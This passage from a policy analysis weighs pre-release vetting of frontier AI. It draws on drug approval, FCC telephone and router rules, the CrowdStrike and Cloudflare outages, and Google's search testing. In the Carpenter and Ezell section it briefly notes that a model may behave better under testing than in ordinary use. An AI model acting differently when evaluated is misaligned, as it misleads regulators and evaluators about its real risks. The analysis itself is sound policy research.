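Amodei also concedes much of what opponents say about approval in medicine. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators in America or Europe, and he wants approval to be faster because AI will produce more and better candidates. He distinguishes AI itself, whose dangers are new and arrive quickly, from the products AI helps to invent, where he worries more about delay. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not show that an AI regulator would avoid the habits he criticises in drug regulators.

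### Evidence that buyers would not otherwise see

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a reason to think that a check before sale could make products more useful and reliable, as well as safer. Before the FDA existed, drug companies sold many products without knowing much about how they worked. Once companies needed evidence to enter the market, they paid for the research, and the results reached doctors, insurers and patients. Doctors and insurers could then refuse drugs that did little good, which gave companies a further reason to make better ones.

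AI buyers have much less information about quality. For example, a hospital choosing between two systems that summarise patient records cannot easily measure which makes more mistakes, so the developer of the more accurate system may struggle to charge more for it. If both developers had to publish results from the same test, the hospital could see which system was better and pay more for it, and both developers would have a stronger reason to improve.

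The institute doubts that fines could produce the same effect, because rich technology companies treat them as a routine expense. A regulator has the most influence just before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its approval. The FDA, for example, has much less power to act once a drug is in use.

Even so, the AI Now Institute does not endorse a new agency for AI, and it thinks FDA-style checks suit finished applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. An examiner can check whether a system for reading X-rays finds tumours, but a general model is much harder to examine because of the variety of requests that Lyons pointed to. The institute also complains that AI policy concentrates on harm and neglects whether products deliver the benefits their makers advertise.

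The American bills would do little to fix that, because reviews for dangerous abilities produce hardly any evidence about accuracy or usefulness. The NSA would also have good reason to keep many of its findings secret. Anthropic's framework would make more information public. Developers would publish test results with major new models and a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. These documents would still cover only catastrophic risks. A vetting requirement that helped the hospital would also have to test ordinary performance, which would cost more.

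### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with medicine in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it can also set rules for how companies run their tests, and companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also behave well because they expect to need approval for later products.

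On this account, testing makes up most of the expense, and the regulator's decision adds comparatively little. A fast decision therefore saves little money if the required tests are long. By the same logic, a review that relies on tests the developer already runs might add little to the developer's costs.

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that let approval work for drugs, and find that frontier AI meets them only in part.

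| What approval needs | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule with a fixed identity | Developers and customers keep changing models through further training and added tools |
| Companies the regulator can identify | Sponsors register the drugs they test | A few developers dominate, but falling costs could bring in many small ones |
| Tests for known harms | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
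| A clear view of the testing | Regulators follow the trials | Developers share little about their models, and their records are inconsistent |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and police make evasion difficult | Foreign or secretive developers may escape, though large training runs are hard to hide |

They think the most serious obstacles are the lack of good tests and the difficulty of enforcement. Drug trials use large numbers of patients to estimate how likely known side effects are. A regulator of frontier AI would have to judge the likelihood of disasters that have never happened, using tests in which a model may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Enforcement is imperfect even in medicine. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

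Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 by letting the government inspect products and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s. After 1962, companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, and by then the science of clinical trials had improved. AI regulation could develop in the same order, starting with registration and incident reports and adding a power of refusal once testers knew what to look for. This would spare developers the cost of bad tests but leave the public exposed in the meantime. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning works poorly if the worst accident comes early.

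A more ambitious design would start the review before training. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to test whether the model meets them. After training, the developer would run those experiments and the regulator would check the results.

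This could reduce the cost of delays, because developers would know the requirements in advance and could build safeguards during training instead of after a review. But developers would need permission to start a large training run, and the government would need skilled staff at every stage. *Certified Safe* itself lists keeping the regulatory burden low as one of the scheme's five main challenges.

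### Private evaluators and industry funding

Another way to avoid queues at a government agency is to let private firms do the testing under public supervision. The government would license evaluators, set their standards, and inspect their work, and developers would have to use one. Amodei proposes this "regulatory markets" approach as an alternative to agency testing. Developers might wait less because several evaluators could work at once and could hire specialists more easily than a government department.

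The public would still pay for supervision. One draft federal bill, GAAIA, would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it oversee independent verification organisations, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Gottheimer's point about security clearances also counts against using private evaluators for the most sensitive tests.

The greater danger is that evaluators serve the companies that pay them. A developer that can choose its evaluator has reason to pick a lenient one, and evaluators that want more work have reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, and former evaluators could be required to wait before taking industry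 jobs.

These safeguards would weaken part of the case for a market. An evaluator that receives its clients by lottery has less reason to be quick or cheap than one that must compete for them. There are also few evaluators to choose from. Anthropic admits that independent evaluation is not yet a mature industry, but it would still require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect.

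Google has proposed a regulator funded by the industry. This would spare taxpayers the expense, and a steady income from companies could pay for enough reviewers to prevent long waits, but the regulator itself would then depend on the companies it oversees. At the FDA, fees from drug companies keep reviews well staffed, but the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies. The AI Now Institute thinks this weakens the FDA's authority and gives the industry leverage over it.

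### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI. They would identify these businesses by features such as their spending on AI research and development. A regulator would examine how each company manages risk across all its work, including models it never sells.

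Such rules mainly reduce the cost of each release. A report due every six months costs about the same whether the developer launches two models or ten, so it gives the developer no reason to launch fewer. A spending threshold also exempts start-ups, and officials would not have to decide whether every update was a "substantial modification". But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and outsiders might not examine it until after its release. A small company that found a cheap way to build one would escape the rules.

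Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regular risk reports would cover all the developer's models together, and a new model would need a separate document only if it was materially more capable in a dangerous area or had materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says a test of abilities may eventually have to replace the computing threshold.

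### Oversight without model licences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of exaggerated claims about AI, favour public oversight but think licensing models is unworkable. They argued in 2023 that the falling cost of training would make licences hard to enforce, and that limiting development to a few approved companies would concentrate power. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they add that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as email providers' fraud filters.

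This approach avoids delaying any model, but it requires many other organisations to strengthen their defences, and some will do so slowly. It works well for fraudulent email, which filters already have to catch, but less well when a model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, because the hospital may need weeks to install a fix. Early access for defenders would help in such cases, and a developer can provide it with or without a licensing system.

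Other critics fear that mandatory review would achieve little without the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Like the deadline in Gottheimer's bill, the requirement would have little force if the agency were short of staff. Developers would pay to comply either way, and the public could benefit very little.

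Anthropic offers legislators several ways to give a review more force while limiting abuse. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent arbitrary decisions, the law could let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an incomplete evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could require it to go to court for any remedy. Anthropic's later draft bill included the court requirement, which could leave a dangerous model on sale during litigation. The framework addresses this delay with a temporary order that takes effect immediately when catastrophe is imminent and lapses if a court does not uphold it within a set period.

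## How far the internet was built without vetting, and what that cost

Opponents of vetting say the internet "improved without anyone's permission". This is true of nearly everything people do on it, but less true of the equipment that connected them to it. For decades, the US government required a check before a company could sell a modem for use on the telephone network, and it still requires one for Wi-Fi routers.

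### What needed no permission

The internet is made up of networks that exchange data in agreed formats, or protocols. Many of these come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a group of volunteer engineers that has met since 1986. Anyone can join its mailing lists and propose a protocol. Participants look for "rough consensus and running code", and a protocol normally needs at least two independent versions that work together before it becomes a full Internet Standard. The IETF publishes its standards for free and cannot make anyone use them.

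Review by the IETF can be slow and demanding, but nobody has to wait for it. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The IETF published its description of HTTP/1.0, the protocol that browsers used to fetch pages, in 1996, after Yahoo, Amazon and eBay had opened.

The US government paid for much of the early internet, and for years the National Science Foundation allowed only research and education traffic on its part of the network. By 1997 the government's policy was to leave businesses alone. In its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the White House listed licensing requirements among the threats to online trade and warned that unnecessary regulation would reduce supply and raise prices. It advised governments to monitor experiments with electronic payments case by case, because the technology was changing too quickly for rigid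 rules. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow the same principles.

The Framework had exceptions. It supported consumer protection law and new copyright treaties, and the administration said it would reconsider its approach to privacy if self-regulation failed. The government had loosened export controls on encryption, but American companies still needed a licence to export strong encryption, so browser makers shipped weaker versions abroad.

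The government lifted most of these controls in 2000, but many servers continued to accept the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that an eavesdropper could trick some modern browsers into using it. The permission requirement therefore made software less safe for years after it ended. But it is an imperfect precedent for AI vetting, because the controls were meant to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, while a safety review is meant to make products safer.

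### AT&T and the Carterfone

Most early home users reached the internet by telephone, and for much of the twentieth century AT&T decided what Americans could attach to their telephone lines. Its terms of service banned any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T's subsidiary, Western Electric, made almost all the equipment.

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, challenged the ban. His Carterfone let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone, and he sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T told customers that using one broke its rules. Carter sued, and the courts referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting.

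AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system to keep it working, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC found no adequate evidence for either claim in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It struck down the ban on connecting outside devices because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, but it left telephone companies free to set reasonable technical standards.

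The new terms still required customers to use AT&T's dialling equipment and to put protective devices between their own equipment and the network. In 1973 state regulators published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had damaged the quality of telephone service, according to History of Computer Communications. Their data came from AT&T, which wanted to reverse the Carterfone decision.

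### A narrow check on telephone equipment

The FCC settled the matter later in the 1970s with a registration scheme, Part 68 of its rules. Before a manufacturer could freely connect a telephone or modem to the network, it had to show that the product would not cause any of four harms:

- electrical danger to telephone workers
- damage to the company's equipment
- faults in its billing machines
- worse service for people other than the device's user and the person at the other end of the call

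Telephone companies had to let customers connect any product that had passed the FCC's review, which did not check whether a modem was fast or well made.

The services that used the line faced no such checks. In 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing as it regulated telephone service, so internet providers and websites could open without its approval. By 1999 hundreds of providers sold unlimited dial-up access for less than $20 a month.

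In the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000), industry commenters agreed that the main fault of Part 68 was how long registration took. The electronics company Thomson estimated that waiting several weeks for approval could cost manufacturers and consumers millions of dollars a year across the industry. The technical rules also fell behind the technology. Modems for DSL, which carries broadband over telephone lines, did not fit the rules, so manufacturers had to ask for waivers. The FCC admitted that this could delay new products.

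At the end of 2000 the FCC handed the technical standards and approvals to private bodies and also let manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The FCC's paperwork estimate for the scheme, *Part 68* (2026), puts the number of products at about 268 a year. Outside certification costs roughly $3,700 per product, which covers about 24 hours of staff time, a $1,500 laboratory test and an $825 filing fee. The FCC expects equipment to cause harm on only about 1,800 of the country's 45 million lines each year.

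This history gives some support to each side of the AI debate. Modems, a computing product, needed approval under telephone rules, although Thierer calls computing "born free". Supporters of vetting can therefore point out that the dial-up internet grew while relying on devices that had to pass a compulsory check. The FCC credits the scheme with lower prices and more choice.

But prices fell largely because Part 68 replaced a monopoly's ban on its competitors, which was much stricter. A review of AI models would add a barrier where the law now has none. Part 68 also covered devices that changed little after sale and whose harms engineers could measure. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI meets neither condition well.

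Part 68 suggests limiting the burden of a review by testing only for a few serious harms to other people. Gottheimer's bill partly follows this approach, since it has a short list of dangers and requires no review of the products that companies build on a model. Even so, a delay would spread further than it did with modems, because a late frontier model would hold up the companies waiting to build on it as well as its developer and customers.

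### How a technical check became a ban

The FCC also approves devices that send radio signals, including Wi-Fi routers, before they go on sale. It mostly checks that they meet technical standards. Wi-Fi uses frequencies that need no individual licence, so people who buy an approved router can use it for any lawful service.

In March 2026 the FCC used this approval process much more broadly. It stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers after the Trump administration found that they posed a severe cybersecurity risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bans Import of New Foreign-Made Wi-Fi Routers* (2026). Already approved models could stay on sale. Jeff Heynen, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Domestic Manufacturing of Routers Unlikely in Near Term* (2026) that factories abroad make or assemble nearly all consumer routers, so the decision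 affected almost the whole market.

A manufacturer can ask the defence or homeland security department for an exemption lasting up to 18 months. It must describe its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan for making routers in the United States. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Routers To The Covered List* explains that the FCC has no discretion over these exemptions. Zyxel and EnGenius have since received exemptions for specific products, according to Telecompaper.

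The security concern was real, since the administration linked routers to recent major hacks. But a plan to open an American factory is little evidence that a particular router is secure. The case supports Castro's warning that a power to approve products can become political, even when it begins as a routine technical check.

Under the FCC's rules, the ban also stopped manufacturers from changing routers that already had approval. The FCC (2026) acknowledged that this included software updates that would protect customers, and it had to issue a waiver, which it later extended to January 2029. Gottheimer's bill could create the same problem if "substantial modification" covered urgent safety fixes to a model, so it would need a clear exception for them.

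### The CrowdStrike failure

Most internet software has no equivalent of Part 68 and relies on developers to fix faults after release. This usually works well, but an update that reaches millions of machines at once can do great damage before anyone can withdraw it.

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early each time the computer starts. A serious fault there can crash the whole machine. Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules that tell Falcon what suspicious behaviour to look for.

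CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. The rule's definition called for 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it. The first rules that the company sent to customers also accepted anything there.

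On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file containing a rule that required a particular value in the 21st position. The company's automatic checker passed the file because it was also written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The computers crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines already stuck, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The file disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Airlines, banks and health services were among those affected. Five days later, more than 97% of the usual number of Falcon installations on Windows were back online, and by 29 July the figure was about 99%.

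The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The estimate leaves out smaller businesses and the rest of the world. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike.

A staged release would probably have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. If the faulty file had first gone to 1% of the machines it eventually disabled, about 85,000 would have failed. The crashes began quickly, so the company could have stopped the release at that point.

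It is less clear that official approval would have helped. CrowdStrike already put each new version of Falcon through a Microsoft certification programme, which tested it with the latest rule files but did not cover files sent out later. A regulator could have insisted on approving every file, but Falcon needs new rules quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. A law requiring staged releases would have dealt with this fault more directly, and companies could have complied without waiting for an official.

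### Cloudflare repeats the mistake

CrowdStrike's explanation was public and widely discussed, but a similar failure occurred 16 months later at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file Cloudflare used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems distributed the new file across its network, but it was too large for the software that read it. Websites and services including X and ChatGPT became unavailable to many users. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, and the remaining systems after nearly six.

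On 5 December, Cloudflare sent another setting to its whole network at once, which disrupted about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. The company then promised to introduce such changes gradually, as it already did with new software.

The repetition of such accidents weakens the argument that companies will learn enough from one another. Cloudflare had strong commercial reasons to avoid an outage and employed experts who understood the danger, yet it still did not release some of its most important files in stages. But it fixed the immediate fault within hours, which few regulators could have done.

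### A weakness that nobody had to fix

Some faults last for decades because fixing them requires thousands of organisations to act. A well-known example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks have used since 1989 to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The original protocol had no way to check whether these announcements were true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to other networks, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

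In 2012 the IETF published the main standards for a partial remedy to false routes. The holder of a block of addresses can sign a digital record stating which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. Adoption was voluntary, and it took until May 2024 for signed records to cover half the routes that use the older and still common type of internet address. The records help only where other networks check them, and they don't stop every kind of false route.

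Companies that run networks have little reason to pay for checking routes, because much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. In June 2024, more than 16 years after the YouTube incident, the FCC proposed that large American broadband providers report on their plans for routing security.

Vetting in 1989 would probably not have prevented the problem. The internet was then a small network whose operators mostly trusted one another, so an examiner would have had little reason to demand protection against false announcements. A later requirement that operators adopt the remedy would have been more useful.

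### Speed and price, reliability and safety

The internet's record on speed favours the opponents of vetting. People could launch services as soon as they worked, and American companies did especially well. Discourse (2021) notes that in 2019 half of the world's 356 private start-ups worth at least $1 billion were based in the United States.

The evidence on price is more mixed, because competition among internet providers and regulation both helped keep access cheap. American telephone companies had to connect customers' modems and carry calls to rival internet providers, and most households paid a flat rate for local calls. In much of Europe, people paid by the minute, which made long sessions online expensive. Low prices are therefore not evidence that the absence of rules made the internet cheap.

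Fixing problems after release has worked less well for reliability and safety. Companies often repaired faults quickly, but faulty updates still harmed millions of people who had no part in the decision to release them. Harm that users did to each other was also hard to correct. One contributor to AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) argues that harmful behaviour online spread with too little accountability. He proposes a bipartisan commission for AI, modelled partly on the FCC's role in the 1990s.

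None of this shows how a vetted internet would have turned out. There was only one global internet, and countries with stricter laws still used its protocols and bought American software. Researchers can count past outages, but not the services a review would have prevented or the failures it would have caught. The effect would also have depended on the kind of review. A check like Part 68 on a few critical systems might have changed little, while requiring approval for every new website could have stopped much of the web from developing.

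France's Minitel is a partial comparison. The state telephone company introduced this network of home terminals in the early 1980s, and services needed official approval. Millions of people used it to bank, buy train tickets and exchange messages years before the web existed, so official control did not prevent useful services. Minitel later lost to the internet and closed in 2012. The approval requirement could explain its decline, but so could the limits of a national system with simple terminals and a central operator.

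## How search engines update without approval, and what a review would add

Search engines fit the opponents' argument better than modems and routers do. No American agency approves changes to a search engine's rankings before launch, and Google makes about 13 changes to its search engine every day. But Google reviewers must approve each change after several rounds of tests, so the success of search is partly due to the company's own vetting.

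### How Google approves a change

Suppose a Google engineer wants searches for tax rates to show newer web pages first. The engineer starts by trying the change in an internal "sandbox", a step Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, described to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Eric Schmidt* (2011).

Human raters then judge the results, following guidelines that Google publishes. As Google (2008) explained, a rater may score a single result or compare two complete sets. For example, the rater might see the present results for "income tax rates" next to the proposed ones, and say which are better and why. Google uses the ratings to judge the change, and they don't directly move any website up or down.

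Google also tries changes on real users. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company usually starts with 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group that keeps the old version. Analysts look at what people click, how long they take to click, how many searches they make and how often they give up. These measures need interpretation, because fewer clicks could mean that the results were poor or that the answer was already on the screen.

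Google handles billions of searches a day, so it can learn a lot by testing a change on a small share of users. Suppose people normally abandon 20% of searches. By comparing a million searches with the change to a million without it, Google could detect a difference of about 0.1 percentage points in that rate, assuming each search is independent. A fault that affected one search in ten million would probably not appear in the test. This limit is more serious for AI if its rare faults are the dangerous ones.

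Experienced engineers and data scientists then review the evidence with legal and privacy experts and decide whether to launch. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change helps people.

Because Google runs search on its own servers, it can reverse or restrict a change after launch. In May 2024 its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, showed some users advice to put glue on pizza. Google had tested the feature on live traffic but still had to restrict it within weeks of its American launch.

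The latest yearly counts on Google's page are for 2023. The table compares them with counts for 2010 from Schmidt's testimony, for 2018 from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, and for 2022 from Resoneo's *Google leak*.

| Year | Side-by-side comparisons | Tests on live users | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,157 | 2,800 | 516 |
| 2018 | 44,155 | 15,096 | 3,234 |
| 2022 | 148,038 | 13,280 | 4,725 |
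| 2023 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 |

Schmidt's figure covers only changes to the ranking algorithm, while the later figures also include new features and changes in appearance. The ninefold rise therefore probably overstates the growth in ranking changes. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google doesn't reveal how many of its launches affect ranking. The counts also can't be used to calculate a rejection rate, because one proposal may go through many tests.

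### What a 30-day review would hold up

Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of the backlog a government review would create. The average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. Google launched 4,781 changes in 2023, or 13.1 a day. If each had to wait 30 days for approval, about 393 finished changes would be waiting at any time.

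If each review took 30 days and none overlapped, a developer that released six frontier models a year would have one under review for about half the year (6 × 30 = 180 days). A 60-day review would double that time.

The agency would also need far more staff to review search. If each change took a reviewer one working week, Google's changes alone would require about 100 reviewers. Holding up half a frontier model could still cost more than holding up all 393 search changes, because one model may be worth more than hundreds of small changes.

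With only a fixed 30-day wait, Google would again launch about 13 changes a day after the first month, each 30 days late. Outdated test results would be a bigger problem. Between testing a change and launching it, Google would alter the search engine in nearly 400 other ways, so it would have to repeat some of the tests.

The law would also have to define what counts as a launch. Each of the 16,871 live tests in 2023 gave some members of the public a version of search that Google had not yet approved for everyone. If these tests needed a 30-day review too, nearly 1,400 of them would be waiting at any given time, and engineers would get the results of each test a month later. If the law exempted tests on a small share of users, Google could still learn most of what it learns now. Lawmakers would have to make the same choice about AI trials with a few customers.

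### Why companies would bundle changes

A company that had to prepare documents for every change would combine many changes into one application. If Google submitted one application a month, it would need only 12 reviews a year, each covering about 400 changes. But a finished change would wait an average of 15 days for the next application and another 30 for the review. At any time, about 590 finished changes would be waiting, compared with 393 under separate reviews.

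Bundling also makes it harder to learn which changes work. In a package of ten changes, nine might each reduce abandoned searches by 0.1 percentage points while the tenth increases them by 0.5. The package would reduce abandoned searches by 0.4 points, so it would look like a success. If Google measured the changes separately, it could drop the harmful one and achieve a reduction of 0.9 points.

Mistakes also become harder to reverse. Engineers must either withdraw the whole package or work out which part caused the trouble. Sometimes two changes that are harmless separately cause a fault together, and a package of ten changes contains 45 possible pairs.

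Google could avoid much of this loss by testing changes separately before bundling them. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 experiments across Google's products, which separate teams can run in parallel without conflict. The damage from bundling would therefore depend heavily on whether the law allowed small live tests before approval.

Developers already bundle changes to training data, training methods and safeguards into each new frontier model. Bundling would matter more for the small updates between models, because developers would have a reason to save them for the next major release if the law counted them as substantial modifications.

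### Harm that Google's tests leave out

Google designed its tests to find out how well search serves the person searching, and the measures it describes don't cover what happens to a website that loses visitors. Schmidt told senators that most changes were imperceptible to users and affected very few websites. But a February 2011 update against low-quality sites, later known as Panda, noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of American searches. Some sites that lost visitors complained that Google had misjudged them.

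Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, said that Google had pushed it down the rankings because it was a competitor. Google replied that people wanted original content and that Foundem mostly copied material from other sites. Ammori and Pelican (2012), whose law firm had Google as a client, took Google's side in *Proposed Remedies for Search Bias*. They cited a British marketing executive who found duplicate content all over Foundem's site and thought its low ranking showed that Google's algorithm worked. Even consultants to Microsoft, Google's rival, conceded that the dispute was difficult to settle without judging the value of individual sites.

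Tests on users would not settle the question either, because people can be satisfied with a page of results without knowing that it leaves out a better price-comparison site.

The same difficulty has returned with AI summaries, which can answer a question without sending the reader to a website. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* reports that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next and that "quality clicks" rose slightly. Google itself defines quality clicks as visits from which people don't quickly return. The total could also stay stable even if some sites lost most of their visitors, as long as others gained.

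A government review would add the most where a company has little reason to measure the harm. An agency could hardly improve on Google's 124,942 side-by-side comparisons for checking whether search results are useful, but it could examine effects on people other than Google's users.

### The proposal for a search regulator

In their 2008 Cornell Law Review paper "Federal Search Commission?", law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued for some regulation of search engines' power to manipulate their results. They said that neither competition nor better technology would stop abuse, and that regulation need not expose trade secrets or violate the First Amendment. They were mainly concerned that a search engine might deliberately suppress a particular website for an illegitimate reason. A regulator could investigate such a case without approving every ranking change in advance.

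Another law professor, Goldman, objected in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that the paper offered little evidence that search engines behaved this way. In *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation* (2007), which Goldman published, Bracha replied that outsiders could hardly know, because search engines kept their methods secret and courts dismissed the lawsuits that might have exposed them. Secrecy explains why evidence was scarce, but it doesn't show that abuse was happening. An investigator with confidential access to the companies' records could have found out whether it was.

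Google opposed the broader idea of "search neutrality", a legal duty to treat websites even-handedly. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, wrote in 2010 that the idea threatened innovation and competition, according to Softpedia's *While the New York Times contemplates search regulation*. Google engineer Singhal (2010) added in *Competition in an Instant* that making the ranking system fully public would help spammers, and that users would leave if Google made its results worse.

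Ammori and Pelican's argument is the closest to the present case against AI vetting. Google was changing its algorithm about 500 times a year, and Ammori and Pelican wrote that letting competitors challenge each change before a technical committee would stop Google's engineering. They pointed to the committee that monitored Microsoft after its own antitrust case, whose staff grew from three people to 40.

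Microsoft's committee mainly dealt with whether other companies' servers could work with Windows, which engineers can test. Nobody has a comparable test for a neutral ranking, because experts can reasonably disagree about the best order of results. Search Engine Land's *Deconstructing search neutrality* explains that the law professor James Grimmelmann also thought search neutrality unworkable, since a search engine has to discriminate between websites to be useful. A review of AI hacking ability falls between the two, because testers can see whether a model broke into a practice network but still have to decide how much skill is too much.

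Supporters of regulating search engines had a precedent for a lighter rule than prior approval. Airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and the systems favoured their owners' flights. From 1984 to 2004, federal rules barred the systems from ranking flights by airline. The rules governed conduct and did not require officials to approve each software update. Ammori and Pelican reply that flights are much easier to compare than websites because they can be judged on price, time and number of stops.

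### Fines and conduct rules in Europe

The European Union also chose to ban certain conduct and punish violations afterwards. Renda (2015) observed in *Searching for harm or harming search* that by 2015 the European Commission seemed to have abandoned search neutrality as a general principle. The Commission pursued a narrower complaint, that Google favoured its own services over its competitors'.

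*The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) traces the European Commission's case against Google from 2010 to 2017, when the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. The Commission had found that visits to certain rival sites fell suddenly, by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany. Google appealed the fine and lost.

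The Digital Markets Act then turned the ban on favouring one's own services into a standing rule for the largest platforms. Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the European Commission opened an investigation 18 days later. On 23 July 2026, the Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google still ranked its own services, including those for flights, hotels, maps and translation, more favourably than similar services from other companies.

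The fine for this was €460 million. IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Google had already started testing new ways to present hotels, flights and shopping, and was still discussing with the Commission how the decision should apply to AI Overviews.

Google could update search without waiting for the Commission's approval, but competitors that lost visitors waited seven years for the Commission's first decision and more than two years for the second.

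The effect on search quality is harder to establish. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to the July decision by saying that regulation should improve products, "not make them worse". Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said the best products should succeed because they are better. Both statements come from parties to the dispute, and neither measures the effect on quality.

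European users lost a convenience in 2024, when Google stopped linking the small maps in its search results to Google Maps. They may also have gained if the rules helped them find a cheaper hotel through a competitor. The Commission's legal test concerns equal treatment, so compliance alone would not show that results had become more useful. A better test would compare how often people in Europe and elsewhere abandoned their searches before and after each change, but Google holds most of the data.

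Google's launches increased greatly between 2010 and 2023, while the Commission was investigating and fining the company. This casts doubt on the broad claim that oversight stops improvement. But no official was approving changes in advance during those years, so the increase doesn't show what mandatory vetting would do.

### Whether competition kept search good

The later American antitrust case against Google weakened Schmidt's claim to senators that Google had to keep improving because users could switch search engines at no cost. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through agreements that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. An internal study had found that Google could make search worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. Google also admitted that it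 changed products without worrying that users might leave.

The court found that one product, Google's text advertisements, actually got worse. In *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Israel quotes the court's finding that advertisers received less information in their reports on search queries and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

The internal study shows that Google could have afforded to let search results deteriorate, but it isn't evidence that Google did so. The court regarded Google's search engine as the best in the industry. Google kept testing and launching thousands of changes a year even though weak competition would have allowed it to do less. It may have feared future competitors, or its engineers may have wanted to build a good product. Either way, users depended on choices that Google's managers were free to change.

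In its 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia left ranking to Google and tried to strengthen its competitors. The judge banned exclusive distribution deals, ordered Google to share some of its search data, and created a technical committee to help enforce the judgment for six years. He refused to make Google offer users a choice of search engines, partly because courts should avoid dictating product design. He also found no basis for banning Google from favouring its own services, and acknowledged that the court had no expertise in running a search engine.

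Frontier AI developers have closer competitors than Google had in search, so they risk losing customers faster if their models become less useful or reliable. Competition does much less to protect people who aren't customers, such as hospital patients when someone uses a model to attack the hospital's computers.

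## Where frontier AI differs from the internet and search

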